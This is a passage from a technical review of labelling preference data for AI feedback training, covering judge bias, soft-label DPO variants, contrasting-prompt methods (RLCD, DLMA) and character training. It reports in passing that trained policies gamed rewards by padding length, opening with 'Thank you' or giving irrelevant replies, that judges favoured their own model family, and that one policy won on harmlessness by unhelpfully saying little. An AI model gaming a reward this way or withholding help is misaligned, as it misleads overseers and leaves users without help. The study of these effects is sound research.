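*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) deliberately used close pairs. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged answers to 29 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The judges' average scores for both sets of answers were above 9 out of 10. They compared each pair fifty times and could declare a tie.

On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own most common verdict on that pair, but the rate varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for one judge, which gave the same verdict all fifty times on 8 questions, and 6% for the other, which did so on 10. On 8 questions per judge, though, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the most common one, and on one reasoning question GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict came up only 44% of the time.

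That is surprisingly consistent for such close pairs. Yagubyan argues that forcing a choice exaggerates differences that barely exist, since the average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. This may be partly right, but the comparisons could also be detecting real differences that a 10-point scale blurs. A single score varies by about 0.6 points from run to run, so the difference between two averages of fifty scores has an error of only about 0.12. The paper tests whether one model's answers scored higher across all the questions, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. A stable verdict on a close pair may therefore reflect a small real difference or a steady bias, and repeating the comparison can't show which.

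The study's main figure for position bias has a similar problem. GPT-4o-mini favoured response A on 21 of the 29 questions (72%), which Yagubyan reads as a preference for whichever response comes first. But GPT-4o-mini had also written response A, and Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may instead have preferred its own answers.

Turning off the randomness in the judge's output cut the flips from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning still reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges disagreed on 7 of the 29 questions. A judge can therefore be very consistent under one prompt and give a different answer under another. Yagubyan also found that a majority of 11 votes had a 95% chance of matching the fifty-vote majority, while the less stable half of the questions needed 15 votes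 to reach 90%. These figures show how many votes it takes to match the judge's own long-run verdict, which may be wrong.

### Self-preference and shared bias

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own family of models. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI response and people did not, one response complied with an inappropriate request and the other refused. Part of the effect may therefore come from a shared standard for when to refuse.

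In ordinary RLAIF, both responses come from the same model, so any bonus the judge gives that model's text goes to both and cancels. The bonus does not cancel when a pair mixes responses from different models. It also would not cancel if the judge favoured typical-sounding text, because one response will be more typical than the other, and on a close pair that difference could decide the label.

Judges from different companies may not be a good check on each other. In Wedgwood and colleagues' data, each judge agreed with people about 70% of the time and with the other two judges about 82% of the time. If each judge were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, two judges would agree on only 58% of pairs (49% where both are right and 9% where both are wrong). The higher agreement means that either the judges share many mistakes or the human labels are noisy.

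Both explanations fit. Suppose that every pair has a better response, that each judge finds it 90% of the time with independent errors, and that the human label matches it 75% of the time. Two judges would then agree on 82% of pairs, and a judge and a person on 70%, even with no shared bias. Two people would agree on about 62%. Yagubyan cites 66% agreement between people on Chatbot Arena, the source of some of these pairs, so noise in the human labels could well account for much of the gap.

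Random errors in the human labels can't explain all of the disagreement, because they would not reverse a preference. All three judges favoured responses built around concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to disfavour them. The disagreement is greater on two collections of Reddit threads, about academic life and legal problems, where GPT-5.1 agreed with users only about 30% of the time. On the academic threads, it favoured longer, more formal answers, while users favoured shorter, more casual ones. Reddit votes are an imperfect measure of good advice, but agreement that far below 50% means that the judge and the users were applying different standards.

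*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind RLCD) analyses how bias shared by AI judges affects quality control. Suppose a system checks a label by asking more judges whether it looks right, and a shared preference for long answers makes each judge approve it 80% of the time, whether or not it is correct. The approvals then carry no information. But if the system assumes that the judges are independent and would approve a wrong label only 30% of the time, each approval multiplies its estimated odds that the label is correct by 2.7. Starting from even odds, five approvals raise its confidence to 99%. These numbers are invented, but the paper proves that confidence in a wrong label can grow without limit in this way. More votes from similar judges don't help, so the system needs evidence that the bias affects differently, such as a fresh label from another source.

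### Asking in both orders

Position bias is the easiest bias to treat, because swapping the responses reverses it. Take two equally good responses, X and Y, and a judge that gives 0.70 to whichever comes first:

| Order shown | Probability that X is better | Probability that Y is better |
|---|---|---|
| X first | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Y first | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the judge saw only one order, the pair would enter the training data with a fairly confident winner. Averaging the two orders correctly makes it a tie. Suppose instead that X is slightly better, by 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The same judge gives X 0.78 when it comes first and 0.39 when it comes second, for an average of 0.58. An unbiased judge would give 0.60, so little is lost. With a much stronger lean of 3, the two scores are 0.97 and 0.07, and the average is 0.52, which still favours X but is barely distinguishable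 from a tie.

Averaging doubles the number of calls to the judge and gives its full benefit only when the average is used as a soft label, because rounding turns 0.52 into a certain win. Averaging also doesn't correct any preference the judge may have for length.

A stricter option is to discard any pair whose verdict flips when the order changes. Lee and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If labels on the flipped pairs were no better than chance, the smallest judge must have been right on about 79% of the remaining pairs, which made up 44% of the set, to reach 62.7% accuracy overall. The largest judge must have been right on 84% of its remaining pairs, which made up 82% of the set. By the $(2a-1)^2$ rule, the smallest judge's stable pairs would carry about 2.3 times as much signal as hard labels on the whole set. These are upper estimates, because averaging both orders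 recovers some signal even from pairs that flip.

Cao and colleagues measured the same trade-off on single attributes. When two judges had chosen different winners, requiring stable answers raised their agreement on attributes from 69.5% to 85.9%. But it cut the share of comparisons where both gave a usable answer from 48% to 22%.

Under the formula for a biased judge, a verdict flips when the difference the judge perceives is smaller than its lean. Discarding flipped pairs therefore removes close pairs, but the size of the lean sets the cutoff. The filter keeps many near-ties when the lean is 0.1 and discards pairs with a clear winner when it is 2. The perceived difference also includes any bias towards length, so a pair of equal quality can pass the filter because one response is longer.

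### Letting the judge call a tie

Offering "tie" alongside A and B is easy, and people often choose it. In Cao and colleagues' collection, all 3,092 tied reference labels come from three human-labelled datasets, where they make up 26% of the pairs; the other fourteen sources have none. This difference probably reflects how each dataset recorded or filtered its labels more than how often its responses were equally good.

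AI judges may not use the tie option in the same way. Yagubyan's judges could declare ties, but on three of the questions where they disagreed, GPT-4.1-mini declared a tie and GPT-4o-mini picked a winner. A judge may also declare a tie because it missed a difference, and in that case dropping the pair is safer than labelling it 0.5.

### Soft labels in direct preference training

The obvious way to bring the judge's confidence into DPO is conservative DPO (cDPO), which uses the soft-label loss from Constitutional AI. Let $q \ge 0.5$ be the soft label for the preferred response and $m = s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)$ the policy's current margin in its favour. cDPO pushes the margin up with strength $q - \sigma(m)$, so it stops when the policy's implied preference $\sigma(m)$ equals $q$ and lowers the margin if $\sigma(m)$ exceeds $q$.

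*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes an alternative called GDPO, which scales the margin inside the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big((2q-1)\,m\big)$$

Under GDPO, a label of 0.5 makes the loss constant, so a tie has no effect on the policy. At the start of training, when $m = 0$, GDPO and cDPO push the policy equally hard, with strength 0.1 if $q = 0.6$. When the policy's implied preference reaches 60%, cDPO stops pushing because it uses the label as a target to match. GDPO uses the label to set how much the pair counts, so it still pushes with strength 0.096.

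The experiments trained PaLM 2 XS on labels from PaLM 2 L, averaged over both orders. In the standard datasets most labels fell between 0.95 and 1, so the researchers built closer pairs by matching the original winners against new responses from PaLM 2 L. They also made a dataset of plans for everyday tasks, and a version of it without the labels of 0.8 and above. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the trained model's response beat one from PaLM 2 L:

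| Training data | Before preference training | DPO, hard labels | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 62.6% | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 62.8% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 47.7% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, confident labels removed | 47.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

GDPO beats hard labels by 2 to 3 points throughout. More surprisingly, cDPO does worse than hard labels, especially where the labels indicate only a modest preference. Bai and colleagues had found soft labels much better than hard ones, but they were training a reward model, and reinforcement learning can keep exploiting a small difference in score. cDPO trains the policy directly, and the label limits how far the policy moves. In a separate test, cDPO predicted the judge's labels on new pairs best of the three methods, so it had learned the preferences well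 without producing better text.

DPO with hard labels also maintained its performance when trained only on pairs with labels below 0.8, about half as much data, so those labels must have carried real signal. But each pair compared a human-written plan with one from PaLM 2 L, so a label of 0.7 there may mean something different from 0.7 on two samples from one model. PaLM 2 L also produced the labels and judged the final results, so a policy that had learned its biases would score higher. The 2 to 3 point gain is good evidence that GDPO makes fuller use of a judge's labels, but weaker evidence that people would prefer the results.

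### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

DPO's stronger push on pairs that the policy ranks the other way does harm when the label is wrong. ROPO, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, eases off on those pairs. Its weight on a pair is

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\;\sigma(-m)\,\big(1 + \alpha\,\sigma(m)\big)$$

where $\alpha \ge 1$ sets how cautious it is. With $\alpha = 10$, a label that the policy strongly disputes gets about a third of the maximum weight. Training alternates with filtering by loss, and new samples from the model make up for some of the discarded pairs. On three datasets with 7-billion-parameter models, flipping up to 40% of the labels at random lowered ROPO's win rate by at most 4%.

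The loss guards against labels that contradict what the policy has already learned, but on a close pair the policy may not have learned a preference. If it has none, then $m = 0$ and the weight is $1 - 1/(1+\alpha)^2$, or 99% of the maximum when $\alpha = 10$, so even a coin-flip label counts almost fully.

The GDPO experiments tested the ROPO loss on ordinary AI labels, with no artificial flips. Its win rates against PaLM 2 L were all within about 1.5 points of plain DPO's, and more often below than above. Adding GDPO's scaling to the ROPO loss raised its win rate on harmless dialogue from 74.1% to 77.3%. The test left out ROPO's filtering and resampling, but it suggests that using the judge's confidence helps more on such data than tolerating random flips.

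### Reweighting what the judge perceives

Judges often agree on how two responses compare on individual attributes but disagree on how much each attribute matters, so one can keep a judge's attribute comparisons and replace its weighting. Cao and colleagues had each judge compare the responses on 87 attributes, presenting the pair in both orders, and fitted the weights that best predicted the reference labels. Average agreement with those labels on held-out pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 reference labels per dataset, Qwen3.5-27B improved from 70.8% to 72.5%.

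This remedy can correct a bias towards length, which swapping the order of the responses cannot. Wordier responses tended to win in one of the 17 datasets and lose in another, and the fitted weights can follow either pattern. The method requires 174 calls to the judge for each pair, although a version with six attributes kept most of the gain on the four judges tested. It also needs labels from a trusted source, which RLAIF was meant to avoid.

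### When neither response is better

Better labelling can recover a difference that a judge missed, and outside labels can determine how to weigh one quality against another. Neither helps when two responses are equally good. A perfect judge would score such a pair 0.5, so it would have no effect under GDPO, and the other remedies can at best discard it. If 80 of every 100 pairs are ties, even perfect labelling leaves only 20 useful pairs of the 100 generated and judged.

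A biased judge can produce a misleading label when two answers are equally good. Suppose one answer is twice as long, and the judge gives it a 0.65 probability of being better in both orders. Averaging the orders still gives 0.65, and the stability filter keeps the pair because the verdict doesn't flip. Other judges with the same bias agree, so further votes make the result look more certain. GDPO gives the label 30% of full strength, which still pushes the policy towards length, though less than a hard label would. Fitted weights might catch the error if reference labels are available for similar pairs, but even then the correct result is a tie. Getting more than 20 useful pairs out of 100 requires responses that differ in quality, which depends on how the policy generates or selects them.

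## Experiments with contrasting prompts

Yang and colleagues tested RLCD in full training runs. They labelled each pair according to the prompts that produced the two responses, without using a judge, then trained a reward model and ran PPO as in ordinary RLAIF.

### The prompts

The generator is a pretrained model that continues text and has not learned to follow instructions, so the contrast has to come from hints in the text. Each conversation ends with "Assistant:", and the model writes the reply that follows. For harmlessness, Yang and colleagues put a short description in brackets before the colon, such as "(harmless, helpful response)" in the positive prompt and "(harmful, unhelpful response)" in the negative one. They wrote sixteen pairs to match the sixteen principles in Constitutional AI, and drew one at random for each conversation. Some pairs describe a character instead, such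 as "(simulating a very kind person)" and "(simulating a really evil person)". For helpfulness, they used a single pair, "(giving a helpful response)" and "(giving an unhelpful response)".

The two prompts should differ only in the desired attribute. Yang and colleagues advise putting more effort into keeping the prompts otherwise alike than into strengthening the contrast, because changing a few words in brackets already produced a difference that training could amplify.

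In both dialogue tasks, the prompts strengthen the contrast by describing the assistant's earlier turns as the opposite of the reply requested. A positive prompt might present the previous replies as toxic and then ask for an inoffensive one, while the negative prompt does the reverse. The positive and negative prompts for story outlines match less closely. One positive prompt opens the reply with "Here is a possible outline with some interesting twists and turns", and its counterpart opens with "Here is a very generic outline". Another negative prompt introduces an outline on a slightly different topic, which makes an irrelevant outline almost certain.

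For the user who wanted to smear someone, RLCD produced the contrasting pair that ordinary RLAIF had not. Given the positive prompt, LLaMA-7B called the accusation a bad idea with serious consequences, and given the negative prompt, it encouraged the user. The contrast is less clean in another example, where a user asks how to vandalize a mailbox. LLaMA-30B's response to the positive prompt says there are lots of ways to help but declines to be specific, while its response to the negative prompt rebukes the user for having immoral and illegal desires. The model seems to have treated the description in brackets as a topic to write about. RLCD still labels the rebuke as the rejected response because it came from the negative prompt.

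### Results at two scales

Yang and colleagues tested the method on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, with about 40,000 prompts for each. Either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B generated the preference data, and in the RLAIF baseline the same model also labeled the responses. The policy trained on this data was always LLaMA-7B.

They compared the final policies in pairs. Human raters scored 200 comparisons for each match-up on an eight-point scale, and GPT-4 picked a winner in 1,000. The two human scores always add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie. The table gives RLCD's result first and RLAIF's second:

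| Attribute compared | People, 7B data | GPT-4, 7B data | People, 30B data | GPT-4, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 / 3.38 | 84.8% / 15.2% | 4.71 / 4.29 | 60.3% / 39.7% |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | 4.64 / 4.36 | 71.0% / 29.0% | 4.50 / 4.50 | 55.3% / 44.7% |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 / 3.12 | 85.4% / 14.6% | 4.51 / 4.49 | 47.8% / 52.2% |
| Outline quality | 5.97 / 3.03 | 78.5% / 21.5% | 4.76 / 4.24 | 35.9% / 64.1% |

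RLCD won easily on all three tasks with data from LLaMA-7B, but people saw almost no difference with data from LLaMA-30B. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the average of 200 ratings has a standard error of about 0.14, so even the leads on harmlessness and outlines could be due to chance.

RLCD's win at 7B was also over a weak baseline. On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred RLCD to the untrained LLaMA-7B 82.8% of the time, slightly less often than it preferred RLCD to RLAIF. By that measure, RLAIF had not made the policy any less harmful. A reward model that Yang and colleagues trained separately on human preferences did rate RLAIF above the untrained model, with scores of 0.26 for the untrained model, 1.11 for RLAIF and 1.43 for RLCD.

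People and GPT-4 disagree about the outlines at 30B. Over 1,000 comparisons, GPT-4 preferred RLAIF by far too wide a margin to be chance, but it agreed with people on only 59% of the 200 outline pairs they also rated. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 agrees with people less when both outputs are fairly good. That may be right, but they trust GPT-4's judgements elsewhere, and 200 human ratings with a narrow lead don't settle the matter.

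### Cleaner labels, and what they bought

The same separately trained reward model served as the standard for label accuracy. Yang and colleagues also tested the reward models from RLAIF and RLCD on 2,000 pairs that people had labelled:

| Task and data generator | Accuracy of the judge's labels | Accuracy of labels by prompt | RLAIF reward model's agreement with people | RLCD reward model's agreement with people |
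|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 44% | 54% | 35.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 46% | 60% | 45.7% | 55.9% |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 56% | 68% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 66% | 74% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

Labelling by prompt is more accurate in every case, but its accuracy is still only 54% to 74%. In the Gaussian model, this would mean that the average responses to the two prompts were only 0.14 to 0.91 standard deviations apart. The true distances are probably larger, because the standard used to measure accuracy contains errors.

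By the $(2a-1)^2$ rule, each helpfulness label from RLCD carries about nine times as much signal as the judge's at 7B and a little over twice as much at 30B. Yet at 30B the two reward models match human preferences equally well, within a sampling error of about 1 point. Perhaps 40,000 pairs were enough to average out most of the judge's noise. RLCD's pairs may also have been easier, and so less useful for learning to rank the harder pairs that people had labelled. Either way, the near tie between the final policies on helpfulness is to be expected.

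The harmlessness results are harder to interpret. RLCD's reward model barely beat chance at 7B, but both people and GPT-4 rated the policy trained with it as much less harmful. RLAIF's reward model at 30B did worse than chance, yet Yang and colleagues still found its policy reasonably good at avoiding harm. They offer several explanations: the principles also call for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness; the human labels may contain errors; and a small judge model prompted to pick the "less harmful" response may react to the word "harmful" and pick the worse one. Agreement with the human labels on these 2,000 pairs evidently predicts the quality of the resulting policy poorly.

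### Was it the contrast or the label?

RLCD changes how the model writes the responses and also how they get their labels. Several variants change only part of this. The table gives the share of GPT-4's verdicts that favoured standard RLCD over each alternative, so a lower figure means a stronger alternative:

| Alternative to RLCD | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| *7B data* | | | |
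| Ordinary RLAIF | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| RLAIF with the judge's labels rounded to hard ones | 85.3% | 87.5% | 71.3% |
| RLAIF with the positive prompt for both responses | 81.2% | 89.9% | 81.0% |
| RLAIF with worked examples for the judge | 80.2% | not tested | not tested |
| RLCD's pairs, relabelled by the judge | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| *30B data* | | | |
| Ordinary RLAIF | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
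| RLAIF with worked examples for the judge | 42.1% | not tested | not tested |
| RLCD's pairs, relabelled by the judge | 54.6% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

Training with hard labels tested whether RLAIF underperformed at 7B only because LLaMA-7B's soft labels were so close to 0.5. Hard labels helped somewhat on outlines and not at all on the other tasks.

When both responses were generated from the positive prompt and the judge chose between them, the results were no better overall than ordinary RLAIF. Yang and colleagues conclude that the contrast between the prompts matters, not the wording of the positive one. Their relabelling experiment complicates that conclusion. They kept RLCD's contrasting pairs but replaced the automatic labels with LLaMA-7B's judgments. The resulting policies lost to RLCD about as badly as ordinary RLAIF did, and worse on outlines. So at 7B, a wider gap between the responses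 did not help when the same judge labelled them. RLCD's advantage came from bypassing a judge that could hardly distinguish good responses from bad ones, even when the difference was large.

At 30B the judge is good enough for the choice of pairs to matter, so the relabelling experiment gives better evidence of how much signal is lost when responses are nearly equal. RLAIF and the relabelled version both use LLaMA-30B's judgements, but only the relabelled version has contrasting pairs. On harmlessness, RLCD's win rate was 60.3% against RLAIF and 54.6% against the relabelled version, which implies a gain of about 6 points from contrasting pairs. There was no such gain on helpfulness or outlines. The two versions were never compared directly, but these results suggest that the loss is modest for this judge and these tasks.

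Worked examples further improved the 30B judge, raising its reward model's agreement with people on harmlessness from 45.7% to 57.0%, slightly above RLCD's. The resulting policy also beat RLCD on harmlessness, partly by saying very little. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it apologized and said it wasn't sure how it could help. GPT-4 judged RLCD more helpful 56.9% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute the policy's lower helpfulness to the borrowed examples, which deal only with harm, and note that RLCD had no worked examples.

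The last variation, at 7B, replaced 20% of each method's data with human labels. GPT-4 still preferred RLCD, in 68.9% of comparisons on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, the latter down from 85.4%. A fairly small share of reliable labels therefore removed most of RLCD's lead on helpfulness.

Yang and colleagues conclude from the 30B runs that if a judge can label close pairs accurately, one could do the opposite of RLCD and push responses closer together to make harder training examples, though they did not try this.

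### What else the labels reward

Even well-matched prompts can't keep every side effect out of the labels, because the wanted attribute may be easy to imitate superficially. Yang and colleagues saw this early on. When the bracketed phrases mentioned politeness, the policy quickly learned to begin most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which raised its reward, so they removed many of these mentions.

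When the harmlessness task used phrases purely about harm, such as "(non-toxic response)", the policy often gave replies that had nothing to do with the conversation, since an irrelevant reply is rarely harmful. GPT-4 still preferred RLCD's replies to RLAIF's 80.3% of the time when asked only which was more acceptable. Even with the standard phrases, the 7B policy's refusals became repetitive. In a sample of its harmlessness replies, 66% of three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 97% for RLAIF. The 30B data did not cause the same drop.

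Length is a bigger problem for the comparison. On helpfulness at 7B, RLCD's replies averaged 118 tokens (words or pieces of words), RLAIF's only 35, and the untrained model's 79. In one example, the prompt asks what Thomas Edison invented. The RLAIF reply is only that he was an American inventor and businessman, while the RLCD reply is a long paragraph that Yang and colleagues present as clearly more comprehensive. It is more comprehensive, but it also wrongly lists the video camera among his inventions. Longer answers are often more helpful, and RLAIF's were too short, so it's unclear how much of the 85.4% reflects better content.

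Length does not fully explain GPT-4's preferences. At 30B, it preferred RLCD's harmlessness replies, which were slightly shorter than RLAIF's, and it preferred RLAIF's outlines even though RLCD's were more than 50% longer.

### Scoring a pair with the same two prompts

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, address pairs like the mailbox one, where the negative prompt happens to produce the better response. Their method, DLMA, generates pairs as RLCD does and then uses the two prompts a second time, as a measuring instrument. For a question $q$, let $a_1$ be the response to the positive prompt $p_+$, and $a_2$ the response to the negative prompt $p_-$. The model computes how probable each response is under each prompt, and the score is

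$$R = \log\frac{\pi(a_1 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_1 \mid p_-, q)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_2 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_2 \mid p_-, q)}$$

Words that make a response safer should be more probable when the prompt asks for safety. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user hates a teacher and the reply begins "That is". The next word is more likely to be "not" under the positive prompt and "good" under the negative one. Adding up these differences over the whole response shows which prompt it fits better. The formula has the same form as DPO's score, with the positively prompted model in place of the policy and the negatively prompted model in place of the reference.

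In one of their examples, Llama 2 was asked for the easiest way to make someone cry. Under the positive prompt it suggested telling them that you never loved them, and under the negative prompt it suggested cutting onions. The score was −6.0, which correctly favoured the response about onions. In another example, the question was about running a real estate scam. One response explained how to avoid such scams and the other how to carry one out, and the score was 6.5.

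DLMA then trains with a modified DPO loss. Writing $m$ for the policy's margin in favour of $a_1$, as before, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(m - 0.2\,R)$$

with $R$ limited to between −40 and 40. The push on the margin has strength $\sigma(0.2R - m)$. At the start of training, when $m = 0$, that is 0.79 for the scam pair and 0.23 for the onion pair, against 0.5 in ordinary DPO. A negative score therefore weakens the push without reversing it, so the policy still learns a little from the wrong label on the onion pair. A pair with a score of zero gets the same treatment as in ordinary DPO, so the method does not remove ties from the data.

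To check the scores, Liu and colleagues compared them with human labels on 1,000 pairs that the model had generated from contrasting prompts, and on pairs from an existing safety dataset. They did the same for models asked directly which response was better:

| Labeller | Agreement with people, model's own pairs | Agreement with people, existing dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B as judge | 56.8% | 52.2% |
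| Llama 2 70B as judge | 66.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 87.4% | 85.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, two-prompt score | 79.4% | 51.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, two-prompt score | 80.4% | 53.6% |

The 7B model's two-prompt score is more accurate than a judge model ten times its size on pairs of responses the 7B model generated, but no better than guessing on responses from other sources. Liu and colleagues explain that those responses differ in many ways besides safety, and all of these differences affect the probabilities.

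The 79.4% makes the score look better than it is, however. A response that the model wrote under the positive prompt will usually be more probable under that prompt than under the negative one, whatever its quality. Averaged over many pairs, $R$ can't be negative, because it equals the sum of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are and are never negative. The score will therefore mostly give the same label as RLCD, and much of its accuracy must come from the positive prompt tending to produce the better response.

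The ablations show more clearly what the score adds. GPT-4 compared DLMA with a version that had no score, which is in effect RLCD's data with DPO training. DLMA won 30% of the comparisons, lost 17% and tied in 53%. This ablation also partly fills a gap that Yang and colleagues acknowledged, since they had tested RLCD only with PPO. Against RLCD itself, DLMA won 43% and lost 25% on the same safety prompts with the 7B model. The 13B results were almost the same.

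Removing the contrasting prompts hurt performance more. Liu and colleagues generated both responses from the same prompt but kept the score, which still tracked GPT-4's preferences on those pairs. Full DLMA beat this version 53% to 24%. In RLCD's 7B runs, the weaker result came from a judge that couldn't tell the responses apart. That can't be the cause here, so this result is better evidence that same-prompt pairs are themselves poorer training data. It isn't conclusive, because without a positive prompt the chosen responses were probably worse as well as closer to the rejected ones, and either change could have hurt performance.

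Repeating the whole procedure gave smaller and smaller gains. On the safety prompts, the second round's policy beat the first's 33% to 23%, and the third's beat the second's 21% to 18%, with ties rising from 44% to 61%. Liu and colleagues also report that training left the text as fluent as before, as measured by perplexity (how poorly GPT-3 predicts the text). This check is doubtful because eleven of their twelve baseline figures are identical to ones Yang and colleagues had published for an earlier generation of models on different sets of prompts.

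### How much the negative prompt adds

Context distillation is a simpler use of the same idea that needs only the positive prompt. The model generates responses with that prompt and is then fine-tuned to produce them without it. Yang and colleagues included it as a baseline, using the same positive responses as RLCD. On harmlessness, people rated the two methods almost equally at 7B (4.51 to 4.49), but they rated RLCD higher at 30B (4.80 to 4.20). RLCD was also clearly ahead on helpfulness at both scales, though its responses on that task were about three times as long.

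The measurements in DLMA's paper agree with the 7B tie. A public model scored the harmfulness of responses to the safety prompts, where lower is better. Llama 2 7B scored 6.28, RLAIF 6.12, context distillation 3.58, RLCD 3.32 and DLMA 1.92. Across two datasets and two model sizes, context distillation achieved between 91% and 97% of RLCD's improvement, calculated from the published scores. The positive prompt therefore accounted for most of RLCD's improvement in harmlessness.

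*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives a reason to expect something similar from DPO. It finds that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and comparatively little on the quality of the rejected ones, which are the responses a negative prompt affects.

Other evidence, however, suggests that contrasting prompts can improve a policy beyond what the positive prompt alone achieves. Context distillation imitates the prompted model and so can at best match it, but DLMA beat Llama 2 running with the positive prompt, 47% to 18%.

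Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, trained with only a negative prompt. Their model writes an instruction meant to make it reason badly on a particular maths problem, for example by acting as a careless reasoner. Training then makes the model less likely to write tokens that are more probable under this instruction than in an uninstructed copy of the model. This comparison is essential because most tokens in a careless solution are ordinary grammar and punctuation, and penalizing those would damage the model's command of language. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, without any correct answers in training. The method makes no preference pairs, so it doesn't test RLCD, but it shows that a model's bad behaviour on request can be a useful signal.

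### Descendants on newer models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat RLCD's central comparison with a current model, though a less prominent one may exist. RLCD compared contrasting prompts with an AI judge that labels pairs of responses to the same prompt. Its results come from 2023 LLaMA models that had no instruction training, and DLMA's come from the next generation. A current model would follow the positive prompt more reliably and be a far better judge than LLaMA-30B, but it might refuse the negative prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that the negative response only has to be worse than the positive one, not dangerous, so they expect the method to work on models that already have safety training.

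*Open Character Training* (2025) describes the most similar recent method, which gives chatbots a character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. A large open model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts in character using the constitution, and its answers become the chosen responses. The model being trained, one of three with 4 to 8 billion parameters, answers the same prompts without any instructions, and its answers become the rejected responses. DPO trains the model on these pairs, with an extra term that directly raises the probability of the chosen responses. In a second stage, the model trains on 12,000 of its own reflections and conversations in character.

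The method works well for training a character. To test whether the character would last, Maiya and colleagues put a reply from the original model into the conversation and asked the trained model to continue. They then used a classifier to identify the persona. After DPO alone, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.66 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.84 for Gemma 3 4B. The second training stage raised these scores to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

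Maiya and colleagues' pairs break the rule that the two responses should differ only in the wanted attribute. A stronger model wrote the chosen response following a constitution, while the rejected response was written with no instructions. If GLM 4.5 Air tends to write longer answers or use different formatting, DPO will teach that along with the sarcasm. Maiya and colleagues report little change in general ability except for the malicious persona, but Qwen's scores on two benchmarks changed by far more than the sampling error under both of the benign personas they tested. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by about 7 points, and its score on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, rose by about 11. These changes could come from the mismatched pairs or from the second stage of training, and the experiments don't separate the two. The experiments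 also don't compare these pairs with judged pairs from a single model.

In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured the unintended effects of a one-sided prompt. In the methods they set out to improve, a model solves a maths problem, and a copy that has seen the correct solution grades each token by how much more or less probable it is for the copy than for the original model. Seeing the solution had about three times as large an average effect on style words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" as on numbers and symbols, where one would expect the main effect (0.263 against 0.083). This is because a model that has seen the solution writes shorter and more confident text. Training on this signal often shortened the model's answers too early and held back its reasoning.

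Their remedy follows the same reasoning as RLCD's matched prompts. They grade each token a second time with an incorrect solution in place of the correct one and subtract the result. What remains for a response $y$ to a problem $x$, with $y_c$ for the correct solution and $y_w$ for the wrong one, is

$$\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_w, y_{<t})$$

at each token $y_t$. This is the log-ratio from DLMA's score, one token at a time. The template around the two solutions is identical, and even the wrong one appears under the heading "Correct final answer". Whatever a reference solution does to the model's style, right or wrong, then largely cancels. On Qwen3 models and Olmo-3-7B-Think, this outperformed both the one-sided methods and standard reinforcement learning on maths and logic problems. It needs an automatic check of which solutions are correct, which tasks like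 harmlessness don't have.

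## Experiments with sampling and selecting response pairs

Contrasting prompts make two responses differ by changing the model's input. Researchers can instead keep one prompt and one judge, and change which responses the judge compares. They can sample with more randomness, draw many responses and pair the best with the worst, or discard pairs whose scores are too close.

The sampling temperature controls how random the responses are. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a temperature of $T$ raises these probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales them. Two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% become 94% and 6% at a temperature of 0.5, and 67% and 33% at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature may well widen the spread in quality, which would make labels more accurate. But it would do so partly by making mistakes more likely, so the average response probably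 gets worse. The responses will also differ more in wording.

### Best against worst of five

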